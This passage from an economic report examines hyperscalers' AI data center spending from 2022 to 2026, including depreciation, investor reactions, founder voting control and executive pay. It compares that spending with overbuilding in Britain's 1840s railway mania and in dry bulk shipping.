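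Neoclouds borrow on tighter terms. Zeoli finds that loans secured on GPUs generally have to be repaid within three to five years, while owners often depreciate the chips over six. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a more generous agreement, in which CoreWeave's lenders accepted equal charges over six years. But the loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid these neoclouds to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. They have to repay from rent, so their ability to repay depends heavily on what the chips earn after the first customer's contract ends.

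### Where the pressure goes

Depreciation rules greatly reduce the pressure that quarterly profit puts on data center spending in the first few years. Under Alphabet's assumptions, only 38 cents of each dollar spent on a server and its share of the building has been deducted from profit after three full years of use. A chief executive who expected to leave by then would have little reason to refuse the purchase based on profit alone.

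The remaining depreciation is charged in later quarters. If Alphabet kept capex at its third-quarter level, depreciation on new equipment would grow by about $1.6 billion every quarter, and income before depreciation would have to grow by the same amount to keep profit steady. The pressure on profit would be strongest if revenue stalled while equipment ordered during earlier growth was still going into service. A write-down could then add several years' worth of charges at once.

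By late 2026 cash had become the tighter limit for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta because each was spending more than its business brought in. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when it reported its third-quarter results, but it kept its spending plan. One analyst quoted by Gerut said the market was punishing the company for paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Cash flow alone doesn't explain the fall, since search revenue had also grown by 12% when analysts expected 15%.

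A company under pressure over cash flow can lease data centers or share ownership of them instead of building its own as it once would have. The obligation then appears in the notes to the quarterly report, and the cost falls in later years. Alphabet gave its total purchase commitments on its earnings call but disclosed its guarantees in the 10-Q, so investors would wait longer to see them if companies filed every six months.

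## What managers and shareholders have done, 2022 to 2026

Since 2024, hyperscalers have usually kept or raised their spending plans whether their shares rose or fell. Alphabet had kept its plan unchanged when its shares closed almost 13% lower on October 29, 2026, the day after its third-quarter results. It was the worst trading day in the company's history. Meta cut its plans after its shares collapsed in 2022, so its case is the main test of whether shareholders can slow a build-out.

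### Spending announcements and share prices

The table lists results announcements that included news about capex. Share price changes are measured from the last close before the results to the next day's close, except where noted in the table.

| Results | Company | Capex plan, $ billion | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 26, 2022 | Meta | First plan for 2023: 34–39 | −25% | Revenue down 4%, profit halved |
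| Feb 1, 2023 | Meta | 34–37 cut to 30–33 | +23% | $40 billion for share buybacks |
| Apr 24, 2024 | Meta | 30–37 raised to 35–40 | −11% | Weak sales forecast |
| Apr 25, 2024 | Alphabet | About 12 or more each quarter | +10% | First dividend |
| Jul 23, 2024 | Alphabet | Unchanged | −5% | YouTube advertising below forecasts |
| Aug 1, 2024 | Amazon | More in the second half than the first | −9% | Weak sales forecast, poor US jobs figures |
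| Sep 9, 2025 | Oracle | 25 raised to 35, for the year to May 2026 | +36% | Unfilled orders more than quadrupled |
| Oct 29, 2025 | Meta | 66–72 raised to 70–72 | −11% | $16 billion tax charge |
| Oct 29, 2025 | Alphabet | 85 raised to 91–93 | +3% | Revenue above forecasts |
| Oct 30, 2025 | Amazon | About 118 raised to 125 | +10% | Fastest AWS growth since 2022 |
| Dec 10, 2025 | Oracle | 35 raised to 50, for the year to May 2026 | −11% | Revenue below forecasts |
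| Jan 28, 2026 | Meta | First plan for 2026: 115–135 | +10% | Strong sales forecast |
| July 2026 | Alphabet | 180–190 raised to 195–205 | Seven large technology companies lost $787 billion in a day | Tesla's results, war with Iran |
| Oct 21, 2026 | Meta | 130–145 raised to 135–145 | −3% the next morning | Revenue above forecasts |
| Oct 28, 2026 | Microsoft | 175 cut to 170 | −0.2% | Cloud revenue up 48% |
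| Oct 28, 2026 | Alphabet | 195–205, unchanged | −13% | Search revenue below forecasts |
| Oct 29, 2026 | Amazon | 220, unchanged | −7% after hours | Weak profit forecast |

Investors rewarded some of the largest increases. Oracle's shares rose 36% in September 2025 when it added $10 billion to its capex plan, because it also reported a huge rise in orders, much of it from OpenAI. Three months later it added another $15 billion and the shares fell 11%. By then its revenue had missed forecasts and investors were worrying about its debt. The shares slid again in June 2026, despite strong quarterly results, when Oracle planned more capex than investors expected, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle slides as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* (2026).

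Meta's investors changed their minds within three months. In October 2025 the company warned that spending would grow much faster in 2026, and its shares fell 11%. In January 2026 it said it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year, up from $72 billion in 2025. The shares rose 10%, helped by a strong sales forecast.

Several companies' stocks fell together in July 2026. *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* (Revell, 2026) attributes the $787 billion loss to Alphabet's and Tesla's spending, but also to uncertainty about the war. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.2% that month, its worst July in 20 years (Subhani, *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype*, 2026). It then rose to a record on October 6.

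Share price results over a longer period were also mixed. Alphabet and Meta both roughly doubled their annual spending plans between October 2025 and October 2026. Over about the same period, Alphabet's shares rose about a fifth and Meta's fell about a tenth, judging by the prices in Moadel's *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (2026). Alphabet's fall on October 29 probably erased most of its gain.

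### Why one-day moves are hard to interpret

Some share prices fell too far for the change in capex alone to explain. In October 2025 Meta raised the midpoint of its capex range by $2 billion and lost about $210 billion of market value. Even if investors expected Meta to waste the whole $2 billion, that would explain only about 1% of the loss. They were also reacting to the warning about 2026 and to the tax charge.

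Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in October 2026 but did not change its capex guidance for the year. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) reports that growth in search revenue had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Investors feared that AI was replacing ordinary search, which supplies much of the cash for Alphabet's data centers. Negative free cash flow may have worried them too, but we can't tell from the share price how much each concern contributed.

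Part of a fall in a company's share price can reflect a fall in the whole market. Meta's shares were down 3% on the morning after its October 2026 results, but a fund that tracks large technology companies was down 2%. Economists subtract the market's move and call the remainder the abnormal return, which here is a fall of about 1%. Moadel suggests that the selling hit Meta hardest that day because, unlike Alphabet and Microsoft, it has no cloud customers to share the cost of its data centers. The Nasdaq also had its steepest one-day fall since June that week, according to The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026).

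Amazon's 7% fall is similarly hard to interpret. The next day, October 30, the Nasdaq fell 2.9%, and its 100 largest non-financial companies lost more than $1 trillion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), links the market's fall partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. Amazon's shares regained nearly 3% on the next trading day, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Stock Rebounds Nearly 3% After Post-Earnings Selloff* (2026).

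Early share-price reactions to results often fade. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in the hours after its October 2026 results, but InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that they finished the next day 0.2% lower. Alphabet's 6% after-hours gain in October 2025 shrank to about 2.5% by the next close. Meta's 3% morning loss in October 2026 instead grew to about 10% by the end of the following week.

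Averaging many announcements would remove only some of this noise. Companies tend to raise their spending when business is good, so a higher capex plan usually arrives with good sales news. An average could then make investors seem to welcome the spending when they are reacting only to the sales. The clearest evidence would come from a company that changed its capex plan on a day with no other news, but that rarely happens because companies announce such changes with their quarterly results.

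### Meta's cuts in 2023

Two days before Meta's October 2022 results, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter asking the company to cut its workforce by at least 20%, reduce annual capex to $25 billion and spend no more than $5 billion a year on virtual reality. Altimeter owned a tiny part of Meta. Meta instead announced plans to increase capex in 2023, and its shares fell by a quarter in a day.

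Two weeks later, on November 9, Meta laid off 11,000 people, about 13% of its workforce, and lowered the top of its 2023 capex forecast from $39 billion to $37 billion. In February 2023 it cut the forecast to between $30 billion and $33 billion. It spent about $28 billion that year, 23% less than the middle of the original range. Meta's shares, which had fallen when investors objected to the original plan, almost tripled in 2023.

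Meta's cut is the clearest case of a hyperscaler giving way to shareholders, but Meta had other reasons to build less. Its revenue was falling because advertisers were spending less and Apple had made it harder to track iPhone users. A company with no outside shareholders might have cut spending too. Amazon also reduced its capex in 2023, mainly because it had built too many warehouses during the pandemic.

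Some of Meta's reduction came from a change in data center design. The company said in February 2023 that it was adopting a cheaper design that suited both AI and other work, and it wrote off about $1.3 billion of data center assets. In July it attributed part of a further cut to late projects and deliveries, which moved spending into 2024.

Meta also protected Reality Labs, its virtual reality division and the favorite project of its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The division lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023, about three times the limit Gerstner had proposed. Shareholders may have persuaded Zuckerberg to spend less overall, but they didn't choose what he cut. The restraint was also brief, and by January 2024 he was planning for Meta to own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year.

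### Plans after later falls

No hyperscaler has publicly made a comparable cut since then. Meta's shares fell 11% in April 2024, but in July it raised the bottom of its capex range. They fell 11% again in October 2025, and in January 2026 it announced a far larger plan. Alphabet's shares fell 7% in February 2025 after it announced plans to spend $75 billion that year, when analysts had expected roughly $58 billion. It spent $91 billion. Amazon's shares fell about 6% in February 2026 after it announced a $200 billion plan. By July, it had raised the plan to $220 billion.

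Microsoft came closest to retreating. Its shares fell 6% after its results in January 2025, and in April it said it was slowing or pausing some early-stage data center projects, including one in Ohio worth $1 billion. But it kept its annual spending target, and by October it was short of capacity. The pause was at most a small concession to shareholders. Microsoft's cut in October 2026 resulted from late deliveries and wasn't a concession.

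Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all told investors in the last week of October 2026 that they would keep spending heavily, as Kitson reports in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (2026). Rivalry or a real belief in future demand fits this behavior better than a desire mainly to impress investors, which should have led managers to slow down once investors began to object.

Existing contracts complicate this conclusion. Managers who regret a plan can't easily withdraw from a chip order or a lease, so spending may continue for a year or more after they change their minds. New commitments are a better sign than total spending of what managers want. Alphabet added $217 billion of purchase commitments in the third quarter of 2026, the same quarter as the July fall.

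Companies can also respond to investors by having customers pay up front. The Information's *Oracle Keeps a Lid on Capex as Customers Pay Up-Front* describes how Oracle held down its capex this way. Oracle could then keep building while its investors saw less cash leave the company.

### What executives said

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, an analyst asked about the return on AI investment. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He argued that Alphabet could use any spare infrastructure elsewhere in its business for a long time.

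In terms of the ordering rule described earlier, Pichai was claiming that being a gigawatt short costs much more than having one idle, but he gave no figures for either. The claim that spare capacity keeps its value is also more plausible for buildings than for chips, which may be several generations old by the time Alphabet needs them.

Zuckerberg made a similar argument on the *Access* podcast in September 2025. He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was riskier. If AI that surpasses people arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, he argued, the company would be badly placed to use it. He also accepted that AI might be in a bubble, and pointed out that Meta, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't depend on raising money to survive.

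A $200 billion loss would have been nearly three times Meta's operating profit for 2024, so even Meta would have struggled to absorb it quickly. On the October 2025 earnings call, Zuckerberg said that in the worst case Meta would slow construction until it needed the capacity it had already built. Meta's cuts in 2023 make that believable, but its commitments are now much larger. Moadel reports that a filing on October 22, 2026 showed commitments well above July's level, mostly for computing power and data center leases.

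Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was under more pressure when he spoke in October 2026, because Amazon had missed forecasts and its free cash flow was negative. Asked how much capex Amazon's growth would require, Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". He said spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but the opportunity didn't allow that. He added, "We can fund this plan." Jassy predicted that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald observes that the trillion-dollar figure didn't distract investors from the disappointing results.

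These statements are better evidence of the argument each company will defend than of its motives, because executives who were building out of vanity, or only because their rivals were, could have given the same reasons. Pichai and Jassy were also speaking to the investors and analysts who help set their companies' share prices. Pichai and Zuckerberg both said that falling behind was the greater danger, the belief that drives an investment race. Jassy relied more on customer demand, and his forecast is specific enough to check. Two years of 40% growth would almost double AWS's revenue by the end of 2028.

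### Who can outvote shareholders

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. At some hyperscalers, founders hold enough votes to decide those elections, usually through dual-class shares, which give some holders more votes per share. The voting figures below come from the proxy statements companies sent shareholders before their 2025 annual meetings. The last column shows 2026 capex plans divided by 2022 spending.

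| Company | Largest individual holders | Share of votes | Growth in capex, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | 4.5 times |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over 50% | 6.5 times |
| Oracle | Larry Ellison | About 40% | 13 times |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | Under 10% | 3.4 times |
| Microsoft | No large individual holder | – | 7 times |

Founder control doesn't predict which of the five companies increased their spending most. Microsoft has no controlling founder, yet its capex grew faster than Meta's or Alphabet's. Microsoft's seven-fold increase is somewhat overstated because its 2026 plan includes finance leases, but the increase would still be large without them. Oracle's growth looks extreme partly because it started from only $5 billion. Five companies are too few to detect a weak effect of founder control.

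Voting control may affect how long a company can persist with an unpopular project. Zuckerberg could keep funding Reality Labs through a slump in Meta's share price, while a hired chief executive without such control might have lost the job. Outside shareholders regularly propose giving every Meta share one vote, but Zuckerberg votes them down. Meta plans to create non-voting shares in 2027, which would let it sell stock without reducing his control.

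Yet Meta, where founder control is strongest of the five, is also the company that cut spending. Founder control didn't protect it from every effect of a low share price. Meta pays many employees partly in shares, so a low price makes it more expensive to keep them. A controlling founder also loses money when the shares fall. Zuckerberg's stake lost about $29 billion in value on October 30, 2025. Because he wasn't about to sell most of his shares, that loss should matter less to him than it would to the managers in Stein's model, who plan to sell soon.

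Their size gives Microsoft and Amazon some protection from activist investors. At the price Moadel quotes for October 2026, 1% of Microsoft would cost about $40 billion, far more than most activist funds could invest. But an activist can succeed with a small stake if other shareholders agree. The hedge fund ValueAct won a seat on Microsoft's board in 2013 with less than 1% of the shares.

Ellison falls between the two groups. His 40% stake would make it very hard to remove Oracle's management against his wishes. But he had pledged more than 300 million Oracle shares as security for personal debts, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. A steep fall in the share price could force a borrower in that position to provide more security or sell shares, so Ellison has a personal reason to watch the price.

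Anthropic went further in the filing for its stock market listing. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026), a trust whose trustees can't directly own company stock elects most of the board. The seven founders own a holding company whose single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose that control once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Public investors bought shares on these terms at $83 each in November 2026. The shares closed at $81.90 on November 24, but a falling price gives those investors almost no power over the company's spending. They could still make future fundraising harder, which matters because Anthropic has such large computing commitments.

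Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, planned to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, though that includes rockets and satellites. SpaceX is another heavy spender controlled by its founder, but founder control does not explain why Microsoft and Amazon also spend heavily.

### Executive pay

Large purchases would immediately reduce executives' pay if that pay depended on free cash flow. The 2025 proxy statements of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta show no such link for their chief executives.

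Microsoft paid Satya Nadella mostly in stock. His cash bonus depended partly on revenue and operating profit, and some of his stock depended on business results and on how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies. A large equipment purchase reduces free cash flow when Microsoft pays for it but reduces operating profit only gradually, through depreciation, so the bonus gave Nadella little reason to refuse one.

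Alphabet also tied part of Pichai's stock award to its return compared with other large American companies. That part would shrink if Alphabet fell behind the others, but not if a slump hit them all equally. Managers with this kind of award may prefer to make the same bets as their competitors, though Alphabet's comparison group includes many companies outside AI.

Amazon set no profit or cash target for Jassy. It paid him a small salary and gave him a large stock award in 2021 that vests over ten years, so he has reason to care about the share price through 2031. Zuckerberg took a salary of $1 and no new stock, and his wealth depends on the shares he already owns.

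Oracle granted Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia large numbers of stock options when they became joint chief executives in September 2025. The options pay only if the share price rises above a fixed exercise price. The shares were at around $300 when the options were granted, and below $100 by December 4, 2026. When shares are this far below the exercise price, options can encourage risk-taking, because the holder gains from a big recovery and loses little from a further fall. But the options might have no effect if the executives think the shares cannot recover, or if the board replaces them.

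Stock awards therefore expose most of these executives to the share price over several years, which may weaken the pressure from a single quarter. This exposure doesn't establish whether they spend too much or too little, because investors have rewarded spending at some times and punished it at others.

### The market falls of November and December 2026

Voters in the American midterm elections on November 3 backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centers. Two days later the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026).

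Shares in suppliers and indebted data center companies fell much further than those of the hyperscalers. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported intraday losses at the chipmakers Nvidia (9%) and AMD (15%) and the neoclouds CoreWeave (12%) and Nebius (15%). Amazon lost 2.5%, and Alphabet and Microsoft about 2% each. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

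The difference offers a rough test of whether investors thought the hyperscalers were overbuilding. New restrictions would force hyperscalers to build less, so if investors had considered the extra data centers a waste, hyperscalers' shares should have done better than the rest of the market. At midday, the Nasdaq was down 5.2%, while Microsoft was down 2.8% and Meta 3.4% (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026). These smaller falls fit that prediction, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that hyperscalers have other businesses while chip makers depend more on construction.

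The Korea Times' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) attributes the fall on November 25 to proposed US tariffs on 14 trading partners, a rise in inflation and investors' expectations of higher interest rates. By late morning Alphabet was down 5%, Amazon 5.4% and Nvidia 8.7%. Dell lost 7% even though it had just raised its annual revenue and profit forecasts. The higher forecasts suggest customers hadn't cut their server orders in response to the market.

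Oracle's shares fell more than 9% on December 4 after news that revenue at OpenAI, one of its customers, had stalled. OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The fall left Oracle's shares at half their value at the start of the year. 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026) explains that investors doubted whether Oracle could recover the cost of its data centers on time and support its debts.

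Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on the day of a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly report (10-Q). The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) also describes a hostile congressional hearing the day before, where senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Ramesh and Li found that investors barely react to a 10-Q when they have already seen the results. They may react much more to a late one, because a delay makes them wonder whether something is wrong with the accounts.

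By December 5, none of the five hyperscalers appeared to have publicly lowered its spending plans because their share prices had fallen. The Korea Times cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States. Both are responses to late deliveries or political opposition more than to share prices. Moving a data center abroad also wouldn't reduce total spending.

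Analysts expected capex to keep growing, but more slowly. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology companies, moved his forecast for the peak in capex growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. He still expected capex to exceed $1 trillion in 2027. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028.

The lack of cuts is weak evidence so far, because the four largest spenders normally update their guidance in late January. Falling share prices are likely to affect companies differently. Microsoft can still pay for its plans from its own cash, whereas Alphabet has been selling stock. After a 13% fall in its share price, a company has to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same amount. Oracle and the neoclouds depend more on lenders, who can refuse to finance the next data center even if the founder or chief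 executive wants to build it.

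## British railways and cargo ships: overbuilding without quarterly reports

All five hyperscalers have reported every quarter throughout the AI boom, so their conduct alone can't show how much they would have built on a different reporting schedule. Older industries allow a partial check. British railway companies in the 1840s reported to their shareholders every half-year, and many cargo ships belong to small family firms with no outside shareholders. If industries like these overbuilt, overbuilding doesn't require quarterly reports, though the reports could still make it worse.

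### Getting a railway approved

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament to build, mainly because it had to force landowners to sell. Promoters deposited detailed plans each November, and Parliament considered them the following year. Campbell and Turner (2012) explain in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* that the application had to include a contract in which subscribers promised 75% of the capital. They paid a 10% deposit at once and the rest in later installments, known as calls.

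Suppose an investor with £100 subscribed for twenty £50 shares by paying £5 on each. If the price rose to £7 when trading began, the investor could sell at a 40% profit. But an original subscriber still owed the other £900 if the company got its Act. A witness told a parliamentary committee, in evidence held by the National Library of New Zealand, that companies called for further payments almost every three months. At £5 a share, the investor would have had to pay £100 a quarter for more than two years.

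In the busiest year, railway companies had to submit their applications to Parliament by November 30, 1845, and a company that missed the deadline had to wait a year while its rivals went ahead. *The Times* counted 1,263 new schemes that autumn, but promoters submitted 562 applications, up from 199 in 1844 and 63 in 1843. A government Railway Board had tried to plan the whole network, but Parliament ignored more than a third of its recommendations, and the board closed in July 1845. Parliament then tended to judge each line separately, even if another line would serve the same towns.

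### What companies built and what shareholders earned

The mileage below comes from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who has studied the boom in detail. The other figures come from *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015), which takes its spending estimates from the historian Brian Mitchell.

| Year | Miles authorized | Construction, % of GDP | Dividends, % of capital invested |
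|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | – | 4.7 |
| 1844 | 805 | – | – |
| 1845 | 2,700 | – | – |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 5.7 | – |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 1848 | – | 4.7 | – |
| 1850 | 8 | – | 2.7 |

Railway spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. Parliament authorized almost 9,500 miles of railway between 1843 and 1847, including lines in Ireland. Great Britain's network grew from about 1,500 miles in 1843 to 5,000 in 1850. Companies opened some of the remaining lines later, but they never built about a third of the authorized mileage.

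Much of the new track ran through thinly populated districts or duplicated existing routes. Passenger numbers rose 180% during the 1840s, but passenger receipts rose only 109%, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less. The established companies' yearly profit per mile fell from £1,811 in 1843 to £1,231 in 1850. Railway shares lost 66% of their value between August 1845 and April 1850.

The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. The shares cost £50 when new, rose as high as £120 and were down to £20 at the end of 1849. Campbell and Turner cite an estimate that the company's pre-boom lines earned a 10.1% return in 1850, while those it added during the boom lost 0.3%.

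Dividends were highest in 1847, the year of the heaviest spending, because many of the new lines hadn't opened yet. Share prices had started to fall two years earlier, once investors saw how many schemes were coming. Odlyzko explains that construction continued because companies had already spent so much that it seemed better to finish the lines for a small return than to abandon them for nothing. If a company had spent £600,000 on a £1 million line that would earn £30,000 a year, spending the remaining £400,000 would return 7.5%, even though the whole project would return only 3%. Hyperscalers with half-finished data centers face the same calculation when their shares fall.

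### Building to keep a rival out

Established companies did most of the expanding, and fear of competition gave them a reason to build lines that looked unprofitable. Suppose a railway earns £100,000 a year, and a £500,000 branch line would add only £5,000 a year, a return of 1%. If a rival would otherwise build the branch and take traffic worth £40,000 a year to the railway, building it leaves the railway £45,000 a year better off, a return of 9%.

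The London and South Western Railway faced this threat. In 1843, its 80-mile line was the only railway between London and Southampton. By 1850, passengers could take the Great Western for the first 56 miles, to Basingstoke, and the London and South Western for only the last 32. This route was eight miles longer, but the Great Western could attract passengers with low fares.

Campbell and Turner used railway timetables to measure how common alternative routes became. They calculated the shortest route between every pair of stations, then removed each stretch of track in turn to see whether passengers could still make the journey. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no substitute. By 1850, only 18% of the same stretches had none.

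They also estimated that the established companies would have faced more competition if they had done nothing or had merged without building. The companies that would have been most exposed to this competition expanded the most, and in 1850 larger railways earned higher returns on capital than smaller ones. Campbell and Turner conclude that managers faced a prisoner's dilemma and mostly responded as well as they could.

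McCartney (2024) rejects that defense in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, arguing that the established railways started the expansion in 1843 and 1844, before the flood of new schemes. McCartney considers the expansion a major managerial failure with disastrous long-term results for shareholders.

The disagreement depends on what rivals would have done if an established company hadn't built its new lines. Campbell and Turner assume that rivals would have built them instead. But if the established companies' own plans provoked those rivals, holding back might have worked better than Campbell and Turner estimate. Their evidence on size is also limited, since they had full profit figures for only 17 companies, and the largest may have owned the best routes. Still, the two accounts are compatible in one respect, because companies can start competing to build by mistake and then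 have good reasons to continue.

American electric utilities show how exclusive territories can remove a company's reason to build early. In the early years, cities often let several companies string wires along the same streets, and 45 electric companies had the legal right to operate in Chicago in 1907. That year Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over electric utilities, and most other states followed within a decade. The commissions generally let one company serve each area and controlled its prices in return. A utility could then wait until its customers needed another power station, because no rival could take them. Exclusive territories didn't end financial excess, however. In the 1920s, holding companies competed to buy local utilities, often with borrowed money, and Samuel Insull's group, the largest in Chicago, collapsed in 1932. The effect of territories is also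 hard to separate from that of price control, since most states introduced them together.

### Half-yearly dividends and George Hudson

Railway managers had no quarterly profit target, but they faced short-term pressure. Companies held shareholder meetings and paid dividends every half-year, and the railway press printed their weekly traffic receipts. Brontë wrote at the end of 1849 that it was doubtful "whether any dividend will be declared this half-year". *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) found that investors predicted short-term changes in dividends well and built them into share prices, but that their longer-term expectations were inaccurate.

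This pressure probably encouraged companies to build. Established railways paid for new lines partly through rights issues, which offer new shares to existing shareholders first. A shareholder who paid a £5 deposit on a new £50 share and sold it for £15 would make £10, as much as two years of dividends at 10% on an old £50 share. McCartney argues that shareholders' high returns depended on rights issues, which helps explain why shareholders supported expansion.

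Some companies went further and used money raised for construction to pay dividends. Suppose a railway with £1 million of capital earns £25,000 in a half-year, enough for a dividend of 5% a year. The directors want to pay 10%, so they take the other £25,000 from what shareholders have just paid toward a new line. The high dividend supports the share price, which makes the next issue of shares easier to sell. That issue can then fund the next dividend. If the company stops expanding, the new capital runs out and the dividend has to fall.

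George Hudson, known as the Railway King, was the most famous offender. His companies controlled over a quarter of England's railways by 1844, according to the Science Museum Group's *George Hudson 1800*. Inquiries later found that the companies had paid dividends out of capital and manipulated their traffic, revenue and spending figures. Hudson was also competing with other railway companies. According to the York Civic Trust, he failed to stop a direct line from London to York, tried to put together a parallel route, and kept buying or leasing lines while railway shares fell.

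Hudson defended his spending in the House of Commons in May 1849. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said the Eastern Counties Railway had spent £5.5 million since he took charge and its yearly income had risen from £228,000 to £800,000. The increase is about 10% of the money spent, but shareholders earned much less than that if Hudson meant income before running costs, as seems likely.

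In evidence also held by the National Library of New Zealand, Sir Edward Watkin, a railway chairman and member of Parliament, told a parliamentary committee that paying dividends from capital had helped stimulate excessive construction. Watkin was looking back over several decades, and his evidence doesn't separate the effect of the dividends from that of competition. Odlyzko regards corruption as only part of the explanation. False accounts could hide poor returns for a while, but the railways would have lacked traffic even if their accounts had been honest.

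Odlyzko puts more weight on investors' beliefs. For years, investors ignored reliable figures showing that demand would be too low to support the planned network. They were not mainly inexperienced people. Campbell and Turner (2012) found that merchants supplied 30.7% of the capital promised to new railways, while women and clergymen, the supposed victims of the boom, supplied 1.2%.

Recent experience had misled investors. Britain's earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, was about half the size of the later one. It seemed to have failed, but the lines did well once they opened. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls it a wildly speculative episode that was profitable for investors.

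The railway boom therefore shows that companies can overbuild without quarterly profit reports, but not that they would do so without any short-term pressure. Half-yearly dividends may have created the kind of short-term pressure in the 1840s that critics now attribute to quarterly earnings.

### Cargo ships and rivals' orders

Shipping is a cleaner test because shareholders' expectations matter less. Many owners of dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as coal, grain and iron ore, are small family firms that borrow from banks. Even the largest owner has only about 3% of the fleet, so nobody can hope to win the whole market by building first. A new ship takes one to four years to arrive and lasts about 25 years. Freight rates can jump before new ships arrive, because customers ship nearly the same amount of cargo whatever it costs.

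Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, examined whether owners order too many ships when business is good. They used data on secondhand prices, earnings and orders from 1976 to 2010, collected by Clarksons, a shipping research firm. An owner's return is what a ship earns plus any change in its resale price. For example, an owner who buys a ship for $50 million, earns $11 million from it over two years and then sells it for $25 million loses $14 million. Greenwood and Hanson tested whether conditions at the time of purchase predicted later returns, after subtracting what the owner could have earned on a safe investment.

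When shipping earnings were high, ship prices were also high and owners invested heavily in new ships, but low returns followed. Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two mistakes by owners, who expect strong demand to last longer than it does and underestimate how many ships their rivals will order in response to the same good news. The second mistake is called competition neglect.

Suppose a ship earns $3 million a year when the fleet matches demand, just enough to justify its cost. Each 1% shortage of ships raises earnings by $200,000, and each 1% surplus lowers them by the same amount. Demand jumps by 10%, so earnings rise to $5 million, but only half of the extra demand will last. Owners order ships until they expect earnings to return to $3 million.

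| Owners' mistake | Growth in the fleet | Actual earnings per ship, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3 |
| They think all the extra demand will last | 10% | 2 |
| They count only half of their rivals' orders | 10% | 2 |
| Both | 20% | 0 |

In the third row, owners correctly expect demand to settle 5% higher and see room for 5% more ships. But they notice only half of what the others are ordering, so the fleet grows by 10% before they think it has grown enough. With both mistakes, it grows by four times the right amount. Either mistake alone produces the same surplus here, so you can't tell from fleet growth which one owners made. Greenwood and Hanson (2013) needed both mistakes to fit their model to the shipping data in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, an earlier version of the study.

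Competition neglect differs from the investment races described earlier, in which firms build more because they know their rivals are building. A shipowner who neglects competition would order fewer ships after learning what the others had ordered.

Doshchyn's *Sinking Ships* (2023) disputes the explanation. Using data through 2020, Doshchyn measured the relationship between ship prices and later returns separately for global recessions and other times. In recessions, unusually low ship prices were followed by high returns. When prices were lower by one standard deviation, a typical-sized movement, returns over the next 12 months were 12 percentage points higher. Outside recessions, Doshchyn found no reliable relationship, so high prices in good times weren't predictably followed by poor returns.

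If owners were overreacting to good news, returns should be predictable after booms too. Doshchyn argues instead that recessions cause fire sales of ships, and that anyone who can still afford to buy earns high returns. Court-ordered auctions of ships become much more common in recessions, which supports this explanation. In the BIS model of the AI race, a bust similarly causes fire sales of chips.

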